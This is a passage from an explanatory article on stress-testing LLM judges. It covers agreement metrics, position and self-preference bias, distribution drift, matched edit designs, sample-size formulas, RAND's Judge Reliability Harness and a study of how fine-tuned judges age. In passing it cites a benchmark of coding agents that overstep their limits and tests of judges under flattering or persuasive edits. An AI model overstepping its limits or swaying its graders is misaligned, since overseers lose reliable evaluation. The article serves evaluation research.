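# Stress-testing LLM judges: distribution drift, ambiguous criteria, long inputs and stronger graded models

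## What an LLM judge is and why average agreement is not enough

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of another model, called the graded model. People can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a human-written example, so they miss much of what makes an open-ended reply good or bad. The judge receives the original question, one or more outputs and usually a rubric (the written grading criteria). Sometimes it also receives a reference answer, which is known to be good. It returns a verdict, often with a short explanation.

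Checking an LLM judge requires a reference label, which is a verdict on the same item from experts, a verifiable answer or executed code.

### Formats, uses and kinds of judge

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes three judging formats. Given three summaries of one news article, a judge using pointwise scoring reads a single summary and gives it, say, 4 out of 5. In pairwise comparison it reads two and picks the better one, and in listwise ranking it reads all three and puts them in order. The results are not always consistent across formats. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give summary A a 5 and summary B a 4, yet prefer B when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A judge that did well on scoring therefore needs to be tested separately before anyone uses it for comparisons.

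The most familiar use of LLM judges is benchmark grading, where verdicts on many open-ended answers are combined into a score or a place on a leaderboard. In training, the verdict can serve as a reward signal, a number that training pushes the graded model to increase, so the judge's mistakes can end up in the model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that training results for phone agents, models that carry out tasks step by step on a phone, broadly followed the accuracy of the judge that supplied the reward. Judges are also used in safety evaluations, for instance to decide whether a chatbot has endorsed a user's delusion.

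The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a grading prompt. A fine-tuned judge is a model, often a smaller one, that has been trained further on examples of judging. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written judgements whose verdicts match the reference label, usually ones produced by a larger teacher model. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of judgements on the same item, one right and one wrong, to make the right one more likely. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned judges can match larger prompted models and resist common biases better. However, they depend on the examples their developers had at the time of training.

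### Measuring agreement with the reference label

Suppose that a judge marks 100 answers as correct or incorrect, and that a verifiable solution supplies the reference label for each. The numbers are invented:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Truly incorrect | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, (63 + 18) / 100 = 81%. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, 63 / 70 = 90%. Specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects, 18 / 30 = 60%. Despite its 81% accuracy, the judge accepts two in five incorrect outputs. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but the set had 30 correct and 70 incorrect outputs, accuracy would drop to 69%.

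Some of that 81% would come about by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge's verdicts were independent of the reference labels. In this set, 70% of the answers are labeled correct and the judge accepts 75%, so by chance the judge would accept an answer labeled correct on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of items and reject an answer labeled incorrect on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.60, so κ = (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.525. The judge has achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A judge that accepted every answer would reach 70% accuracy on this set with a kappa of zero.

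Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.02 on another. The paper explains that violations were so rare that the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) came close to 1, so a few disagreements lowered kappa sharply. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for this reason.

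Raw agreement is not enough to evaluate a judge, though. Suppose 100 runs include three violations, and a judge flags only one run, which is not a violation. Raw agreement is 96% and kappa is about −0.02. The low kappa is fair here because the judge missed every violation, as its specificity (the share of violations it flagged) of zero out of three also shows.

Low specificity is a practical problem. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which screened the conversations of a deployed food-ordering agent, caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed. (Papers on fault detection often treat the fault as the positive case and call this share recall or sensitivity, so it pays to check the definition before comparing figures.)

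Sensitivity and specificity are also informative only together, because a judge can flag many faulty runs without detecting the faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected any of them, because its input was identical to that of the clean run, and it flagged clean runs at the same rate. When the same model was told to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

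A stricter measure for pairwise judges is consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better answer in both presentation orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets about 50% ordinary accuracy on a balanced set but 0% consistent accuracy. A judge that guesses at random in each order gets 25% consistent accuracy, which is the chance baseline.

Finally, rank correlation asks whether the judge puts whole models in the right order. Spearman's version, for n models without ties, is

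ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's rank under the judge and its true rank. With five models and the top two swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.90. The most accurate judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reached 0.97 against human success rates across 24 agents. But a judge that overrated every model by 20 points would still score a perfect 1, so a good rank correlation is no evidence that the scores themselves are right.

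### The 2023 figure of over 80%

Much of the early confidence in judges comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared verdicts by GPT-4, then a leading model, on answers from six chat models with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans themselves.

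Both figures exclude ties. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts. The 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. The rest involved a tie or a GPT-4 verdict that changed when the two answers were swapped, which Zheng and colleagues counted as a tie.

The result was valid, but it depended on the mix of answers being compared. Agreement ran from about 70% when the two compared models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. The same judge would therefore score about 85% on a test set split evenly between close and lopsided pairs, and about 70% on a set of only close pairs. A developer comparing two versions of the same model is likely to have close pairs. The MT-Bench answers were also short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 194 tokens (word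 fragments) per MT-Bench answer, compared with about 9,250 in its own collection of research reports, surveys and other long texts.

The MT-Bench figure predicts little about how a judge will score on other benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on several benchmarks in spring 2026. Llama 3.3 70B scored 84% on MT-Bench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85%. On JudgeBench, whose labels rest on objective correctness, Llama scored 66% and Opus scored 96%.

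Norman and colleagues also report that kappa on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance doesn't seem to account for all of it. With 85% agreement and their figure of one third for chance, kappa would be about 0.78, whereas they report about 0.48. More likely, their agreement figure leaves out ties and their kappa includes them, in which case the two aren't comparable because they cover different items. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted.

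An average can also hide differences between criteria within a single evaluation. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges graded chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappa with the human consensus averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

Three biases recur throughout this literature. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs but reversed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their content. The same researchers found almost no length bias, though only under one comparison prompt. Self-preference bias is a tendency to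 favour the judge's own outputs. In 2023, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call it a bias.

### Four conditions that need their own tests

A judge that passed validation can still fail when the outputs are of a new kind, the criteria are vague, the inputs are very long, or the graded model is more capable than the judge.

Distribution drift occurs when the questions or outputs given to a judge differ from those used to train or validate it. Singh and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter judge on maths answers from older, weaker models. On the same set of unseen questions, its consistent accuracy was 71.4% for answers from weaker models and 65.2% for answers from newer, stronger ones.

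When criteria are vague, more than one rating may be reasonable, and the judge's measured agreement then depends on the choice of reference label. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority of experts.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges' accuracy in comparing records of agents' work held roughly steady below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance.

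A judge can also misgrade models that are more capable than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grading in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. When the judge's answer is wrong, a better model that answers correctly loses the mark, and a weaker model that makes the same mistake gains one. Every judge in the study underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself and overestimated the accuracy of weaker ones.

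In practice these conditions arrive together. A new model may write unfamiliar answers that are also longer and better than the old ones, and it would be unclear from a drop in agreement which change caused it. The new answers given to the 24-billion-parameter judge, for example, were both unfamiliar and from stronger models. Singh and colleagues could separate the two effects because they also trained the same base model on the stronger models' answers, and that version scored 71.1% on them. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliarity, which retraining could repair. Retraining would not fix a rubric on which the experts disagree. Errors can also cancel out, so a judge that has become too lenient on one kind of output and too harsh on another may give the same average score as before.

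## Designing a stress test: labels, controls and sample size

To find out which condition has lowered a judge's accuracy, a tester has to vary each condition while keeping everything else constant. The same seven steps work for all four conditions. The example here is a company that uses a judge to decide whether a new version of its support chatbot can replace the old one.

1. State the decision that depends on the judge. If the company releases any version whose replies the judge accepts 90% of the time, wrongly accepted replies do the damage, so the test has to measure specificity. If the judge only ranks versions, an error that affects every version equally does little harm.
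2. Choose the condition. Suppose the new version writes much longer replies, so the company tests length.
3. Obtain reference labels for the test items.
4. Build a baseline slice and a stressed slice, two sets of items that differ, as far as possible, only in length.
5. Fix the pass mark before seeing any results, for example "specificity falls by less than five points". A tester who sets it afterwards can always find a mark that the judge meets.
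6. Run the judge on both slices with the same model version, rubric and settings. Running the baseline slice twice shows how often verdicts change when the input doesn't.
7. Read the errors one by one. Some will turn out to be mistakes in the labels. Others may have a common cause, such as faults near the end of long replies, which an average would not show.

Before collecting human labels, a tester can check with little work whether the judge's scoring is stable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, make trivial edits to the judge's prompt (a typo, extra line breaks, a few synonyms) and compare the judge with people only if its scoring stays stable. They estimate the underlying quality of each text, then measure how much the spread of quality within each score varies between prompt versions. They accept a variation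 below 0.1. GPT-4o mini, grading summaries, passed on relevance (0.04) but failed on consistency (0.92).

### Sources of reference labels

| Source | Main cost | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable answer | Low once an answer key exists | Checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can pass |
| Executed code | Writing the tests and a safe place to run them | Thin tests pass faulty programs, and over-specific tests fail correct ones |
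| Expert panel | Expert time, often several people per item | Experts disagree, or overlook the same fault |
| Planted errors | Low per item, plus human review | Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |

Answer keys and code tests can label thousands of items cheaply, but mostly in fields with checkable results, such as maths and programming. A judge that does well on these items may still do badly on the open-ended advice the company needs it to grade.

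Expert labels cover that, but they are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes five minutes per label at $500 an hour for medical texts, or about $42 a label. Having a second expert catch the first one's mistakes would add to that cost.

To plant an error, the tester takes a good output, damages it in one place, and labels it according to that change. Mohammadi's simulated support desk used this method. The label is correct only if the original was sound and the edit made it worse, so the tester needs to check both.

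### Why another judge cannot supply the labels

If the reference labels come from a stronger judge, the test measures agreement between two judges, which can be high because they make the same mistakes. For example, two judges that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items agree on 60% of items if their errors never overlap and on 100% if their errors always coincide.

Real judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran five small open-weight models with two prompts each, which made ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ̄, was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is

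n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

More capable judges were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

This matters for a stress test because shared errors can hide a fall in accuracy. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the same three judges averaged only 71%, with an error correlation of 0.60. From those averages, two such judges would agree with each other on roughly 94% of the RewardBench pairs and 84% of the safety pairs. A tester who used one of them to label items for another would record a fall of 10 points, when accuracy against the datasets' own labels fell by 21. (Some of the 21 points may come from noisier labels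 in the safety set.)

Adding judges helps less than one might hope. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent judges, and its best member outperformed the majority vote. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 26% of the invalid labels went undetected by all 14 models that checked them. Using a different type of automatic grader doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two commercial "decision models" and the LLM judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Taking labels from a model in the judge's own family is especially risky, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrated weaker models from their own provider the most.

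Other judges can still help to pick out doubtful items, as long as people or a verifiable result decide the label.

### Matched designs and the two kinds of edit

The simplest test uses different items for the two slices. But long answers, for example, often respond to harder questions, so a judge could do worse on them for reasons unrelated to length. A matched design avoids this problem by showing the judge each item in both plain and altered form, with the same question and answer, so that each item serves as its own control.

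*Jagged Judges* (2026) builds on this idea. The judge first grades every item without pressure at temperature 0, a setting that keeps random variation low, and that verdict becomes the item's anchor. The judge then grades the same items after format changes, flattering prompts or attempts at persuasion. On a yes-or-no scale any flip counts as a change, and on a five-point scale the score normally has to move by at least two points. The rate of changed verdicts measures stability, not accuracy, because a flip away from a wrong verdict is an improvement. With reference labels, a tester can count items that turn wrong separately from items that turn right.

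A test needs both edits that preserve meaning, which should leave the score unchanged, and edits that change meaning, which should change the score. If the test used only meaning-preserving edits, a judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass.

Fixed rules can produce edits that preserve meaning. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) alters only spelling and punctuation and assumes that the original labels still apply, without checking each item. That assumption is reasonable for a stray comma but weaker for a model-written paraphrase, which can drop a qualification or correct a mistake.

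The most informative meaning-changing edits are small. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) makes one small change to a document and has a judge assess how well the edited text preserves the original meaning. It keeps the change fixed while varying its position, the surrounding text and the prompt's definition of similarity. This distinguishes a judge that cannot recognise an error from one that misses it in certain places.

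A tester can create a full match for length by padding an answer, and for ambiguous criteria by giving the judge a vaguer version of the same rubric. A full match isn't possible for model strength, because turning a weak model's answer into a strong model's answer would change its content. The best available match is to have both models answer the same questions.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

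RAND, an American research organisation, has released an open-source tool that automates much of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and reports trials on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content more broadly, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks that an agent carries out in several steps.

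The tool's only meaning-changing edit for ordinary text is the label flip, which rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric or reverses the correct verdict. The meaning-preserving edits change the layout (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter. The tool also submits exact duplicates to measure random variation. For graded scales, it writes new examples for each score level. If a checking model finds that an example doesn't match its target score, the tool tries again at a higher temperature.

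Agent transcripts need more care because a change to one step can contradict a later step. One model plans the edits, a second makes them message by message, and a third keeps a running summary so that later edits fit the earlier ones. An optional fourth model confirms that the edited transcript now breaks the rubric, or satisfies it in the opposite test.

In the trial, GPT-4o mini wrote the edits for the three text benchmarks and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. When Gemini 3 Pro raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked the edit instead. A human reviewer then accepted, corrected or rejected each item. The reviewers changed nothing on the text benchmarks. On AgentHarm, they corrected 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. They corrected only 2 of the 16 transcripts edited to comply.

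The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected score, averaged over each benchmark's tests.

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm | Dollars per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% | 0.022 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% | 0.008 |
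| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 0.001 |

Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest judge, came first or tied for first on three benchmarks. All four judges did worst on PERSUADE, which requires an exact match on a six-point scale, a harder task than answering yes or no.

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes hurt judges more than paraphrases do, but much of the apparent sensitivity to layout on the PERSUADE benchmark could be ordinary inconsistency. The judges averaged 35%, 52.5% and 40% on the three layout edits, 60% on paraphrases and 37.5% on exact duplicates.

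With the duplicates as a rough baseline, the results differ by benchmark. On HarmBench the judges averaged 68% on duplicates, 72% on paraphrases and between 50% and 62% on layout edits, which fits the conclusion. On FORTRESS they averaged 83% on duplicates, between 73% and 83% on layout edits and only 58% on paraphrases, which suggests the opposite.

The label flips are the most worrying result. The judges gave the expected verdict on 63% of them on HarmBench and 50% on FORTRESS, which is chance level for a yes-or-no verdict. Either the judges missed obvious violations, or GPT-4o mini produced weak ones because it tends to avoid writing dangerous content. The human review makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

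These figures all rest on very few items. Dev and colleagues selected ten per text benchmark to limit cost and reviewing time. If a judge gets six of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 planted violations and GPT-4o caught 14. Even if GPT-4o caught everything Opus did plus three more, an exact test on those three transcripts gives p = 0.25. The trial shows how the tool works and where to look more closely, but it is too small to rank the judges.

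### How many items the test needs

The convention is a 5% significance level and 80% power. The test then has a 5% chance of showing a change in the judge's accuracy when there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a drop of the size it was designed to detect.

For two slices with different items, the standard formula is

n per slice = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two slices, z_α/2 is 1.96 for 5% significance and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 85% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.10² ≈ 247 items per slice. For a fall half that size, from 85% to 80%, it gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 902, almost four times as many. *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, gives a variant that requires three or four more items per slice.

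In a matched design, only the items on which the judge's correctness changes carry information about the fall. Let p_d be their share of all items and δ the net fall. The formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987, as given in *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, is

n = [z_α/2 √p_d + z_β √(p_d − δ²)]² / δ²

Suppose that under stress the judge's verdict changes from right to wrong on 14% of items and from wrong to right on 4%. Then p_d is 0.18 and δ is 0.10, and the test needs [1.96 × 0.424 + 0.84 × 0.412]² / 0.01 ≈ 139 pairs. A simpler approximation from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives 134.

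| Design | Fall to detect | Items to label |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slices | 85% to 75% | 494 (247 per slice) |
| Separate slices | 85% to 80% | 1,804 (902 per slice) |
| Matched, 14% turn wrong and 4% turn right | 10 points | 139 |
| Matched, 20% turn wrong and 10% turn right | 10 points | 233 |

If the edit preserves the label, one label covers both versions of an item. At $42 each, 139 labels cost about $5,800 and 494 cost about $20,600. As the last row shows, detecting the same net fall takes more pairs when verdicts change in both directions, so a small pilot run to estimate p_d is worthwhile.

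Across 40 comparisons of models that had answered the same questions, Kotawala found that the formula for separate groups required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the matched formula. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the output of an ordinary sample-size calculator by one minus the correlation between the paired results. For three of the five tools and formulas checked, this shortcut gives half the correct number of items, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

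The matching significance test is McNemar's. If b items turn wrong and c turn right, the change is significant when (b − c)² / (b + c) exceeds 3.84. With 19 turning wrong and 6 turning right, the result is 6.76, so the fall in accuracy is significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends this plain version or the "mid-p" version, which needs at most three more pairs. The exact conditional version, still common in software, has considerably less power.

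Very small tests can detect very little. If five verdicts change and all five turn wrong, the exact p-value is still 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared model and human judges on planted faults in 48 categories, with at most eight clips in each. Seven categories seemed to show a difference when the model and human verdicts were treated as separate groups, but only two did under the exact matched test.

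Several mistakes make a test look larger than it is:

- The formulas apply to the items that count towards the measure. To detect a fall in specificity from 85% to 75% with separate slices, each slice needs 247 truly incorrect outputs. If 30% of outputs are incorrect, that means about 820 items per slice.
- Several edits of one item, or several judges' votes on it, are not separate observations. When Hossain and colleagues treated the votes of ten judges as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons came out as significant only because of that assumption.
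- Testing several conditions raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% by four for four separate tests raises the 247 items to about 351.

A judge passes only if the whole confidence interval for the fall stays within the pass mark, so a non-significant result isn't enough. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used 400 matched items, recommends treating such results as no evidence of an effect at that sample size. Suppose 139 pairs show no net fall, with 5% of items changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The interval still runs from a fall of about 5.3 points to an equal rise, so the judge would narrowly miss a five-point pass mark.

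### Choosing which items people should label

When labels cost $42 each, it makes sense to ask whether some items are more useful to label than others. Unell and colleagues propose Metric Match, which uses other models to choose items for people to label.

The judge and several helper models first score every item. The method calculates how closely the judge agrees with the helpers across the whole set. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows and keeps the one whose judge-helper agreement is closest to that overall figure. People label only this subset, and the judge's agreement with them becomes the estimate. The method assumes that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

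Unell and colleagues tested this with five models, each used as the judge in turn, and 15 sets of human ratings of summaries, stories and medical texts. They used labels for 5 to 50 out of 300 items. The average error was 18.7% smaller than with randomly chosen items, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. In the best medical case, 25 labels were as effective as 50 randomly chosen ones, which saved $1,042.

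The advantage is less dependable in any single test. Averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match had the smaller error in 84% of the combinations of judge, ratings and budget, but it won only 54% of individual trials. Unell and colleagues show why. With C candidate subsets, the chance of beating a random subset is

1 − E[R] / (C + 1)

where E[R] is the chosen subset's expected rank among the candidates by its true error. With 20 candidates, a 54% win rate corresponds to an average rank of about 9.7, against 10.5 for a blind choice. For one of the four agreement measures, Krippendorff's alpha, the method won fewer than half of the trials once the budget reached 35 labels.

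The resulting estimate may be biased. Unell and colleagues accept this because, with very few labels, an estimate from a random sample can be further off. The bias becomes serious when the judge's agreement with the helpers no longer tracks its agreement with people, which is likely if all the models misread long or unfamiliar answers in the same way. A stress test deliberately includes such answers, so the bias may differ between the baseline slice and the stressed slice, and the tester could mistake that difference for a fall in accuracy.

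Other ways of choosing items can distort the estimate far more. Suppose models disagree on 200 of 1,000 items, and the judge is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 88%, but a tester who labels only the disputed items will report 60%. Labelling 100 items of each kind and taking a plain average gives 77.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives the correct 88%.

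Such weights require a known chance of selection for every item, which Metric Match doesn't provide. The sample-size formulas also assume random selection. Metric Match is therefore better suited to an early estimate from a few dozen labels, and the pass-or-fail comparison needs random or properly weighted items. Labels from a random sample can also be used later to correct the judge's scores.

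## Testing a judge on outputs unlike those it was trained on

Suppose the company with the support chatbot has fine-tuned a judge on last year's conversations. The questions may change if customers start asking about tax refunds instead of deliveries. The graded model may change if the company replaces the model behind the chatbot. Or the style may change while the content stays the same, if someone tells the chatbot to write its usual advice as a bulleted list. Each kind of drift needs its own stressed slice, because each test has to hold something different fixed.

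| Kind of drift | What differs between the slices | What stays fixed | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | The questions | The graded model and its settings | New labels for both slices |
| New graded model | The model that answers | The questions | New labels for both slices |
| New style | Wording and layout | The question and the content of the answer | Original labels, after a check |

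To test a judge on new questions, the tester collects answers to both old and new questions from the same graded model. For a fine-tuned judge, the old questions should come from its training set, with freshly sampled answers, so the judge has seen the questions but not the answers. The old and new slices contain different questions, so the test needs the larger sample sizes for separate slices.

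To test a judge on a new model's outputs, the tester gives the old and new models the same questions. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the tester may need many more of its answers to find enough incorrect ones to measure the judge's specificity.

To test a judge on a new style, the tester has another model rewrite each answer in that style. A person then labels a sample of the rewrites without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels agree, the tester can use the original labels for the remaining rewrites.

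The same slices work for a prompted judge if its validation set takes the place of the training set. Scores can also change because a provider has updated the judge's model. *Who Drifted* (2026) detects this by having the judge re-grade a fixed set of human-labeled items, since only a change in the judge can change those scores.

### How the shelf-life study was built

Singh and colleagues tested new questions and new graded models on the same data, so the two effects can be compared directly. They treat a pairwise judge's input as drawn from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses, and either can shift without the other.

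The questions came from DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Both sets have known answers. Each of nine open-weight models answered every question 20 times. Singh and colleagues grouped the models as weak or strong by pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. On DeepScaleR, the four weak models scored between 0.17 and 0.26 and the five strong ones between 0.42 and 0.50. The weak models were mostly older (Gemma 2 9B, for example) and the strong ones mostly newer (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B), so going from weak to strong models approximates how models change over time.

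Each test item pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, both from the same model. If the answers came from different models, a judge could learn that answers in one model's style are usually correct. The weak and strong test sets use the same questions, so different questions can't explain a difference in accuracy between them.

Singh and colleagues trained three base models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small (Mistral 24B below). They trained each with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with both at once, using example judgements written by GPT-4o. To avoid self-preference bias, they trained no judge on answers from its own base model. On DeepScaleR, they trained each judge on 70,000 pairs, and each test set had 2,500 pairs, presented in both orders. All scores are consistent accuracy.

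### Five measures of a judge's shelf life

Acc_e(J_t) is the accuracy of a judge trained on answers of type t and tested on answers of type e, where t and e can each be weak or strong. The table gives the five measures for Mistral 24B trained with DPO on DeepScaleR. All tests use questions outside the training set, except that QuestionGen also uses training questions for comparison.

| Measure | Definition | Mistral 24B with DPO, in points |
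|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37 |
| BackCompatibility | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 |
| CompatibilityShift | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) | 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43 |
| QuestionGen, weak answers | Unseen minus seen questions, for J_weak | 68.56 − 76.57 = −8.01 |
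| QuestionGen, strong answers | Unseen minus seen questions, for J_strong | 69.73 − 79.12 = −9.39 |

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a team keeps an old judge and starts grading newer models. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy the team would gain on those newer models by training a replacement judge on their answers. BackCompatibility is the accuracy gained or lost by using that replacement on older models. CompatibilityShift compares the replacement's accuracy on older models' answers with its accuracy on answers from the newer models it was trained on. QuestionGen is the change in accuracy when the questions are new to the judge but the answers still come from the same models.

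Across the nine combinations of base model and training method on DeepScaleR, FutureProof ranged from −6.2 to −0.9 points and RefreshAdvantage from +0.3 to +7.6 points.

In the paper's table of raw scores, the 7.6-point gain belongs to Ministral 8B with the combined method, but the text attributes it to Mistral 24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more from fresh data. The table doesn't support that conclusion. With DPO alone, Mistral 24B gained 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral 8B (4.3) and less than Llama 3.1 8B (7.0).

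BackCompatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1, so a refreshed judge usually loses little on older answers and sometimes improves. Mistral 24B lost between 1.6 and 2.9 points on weak answers under every training method, which a team that still grades older models would notice, so Singh and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call retraining universally beneficial. CompatibilityShift was negative in eight of nine cases.

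The largest drops came from new questions. QuestionGen was negative in 17 of 18 comparisons and reached −10.2. Mistral 24B with DPO dropped 8 to 9 points on unseen questions and 3 points with the move to stronger models. The untrained model's accuracy differed by less than half a point between the two sets of questions, so the unseen questions were no harder. The trained judge may remember the answers to its training questions, which would explain the drop, though the study doesn't test this. A tester who validates a fine-tuned judge on questions from its training set will overestimate its accuracy on new questions, even if the answers being graded are all new.

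The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues report results for two of the three base models. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. Singh and colleagues suggest that drift affects judges less on knowledge questions than on long mathematical reasoning. Drift results from one field therefore don't reliably predict those in another.

### Separating harder answers from a training mismatch

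A negative FutureProof score doesn't prove that the judge's training data are out of date. Mistral 24B without training on either kind of answer also scored lower on the strong models' answers (38.03%) than on the weak models' (40.75%). Right and wrong answers were harder to tell apart in the strong models' pairs, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. The 3.20-point drop for the judge trained on weak models' answers therefore reflects both harder pairs and a mismatch between training and test data.

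Subtracting the untrained model's fall of 2.72 points is not a reliable way to isolate the effect of the mismatch, even though it leaves a difference of 0.48. The untrained model is much closer to the 25% expected from guessing, and there is no reason to assume that harder items lower a score of 40% by as many points as a score of 68%. Comparing two trained judges is sounder.

| | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
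|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak answers | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| Trained on strong answers | 66.30 | 69.73 |

On strong answers, the strong-trained judge leads by 4.37 points. On weak answers, it trails by 2.26. The difference between these two differences is the interaction:

(69.73 − 65.36) − (66.30 − 68.56) = 4.37 + 2.26 = 6.63 points

To see why this isolates the mismatch, suppose that each score is the sum of the judge's general skill, the easiness of the test set and a loss when training and test don't match:

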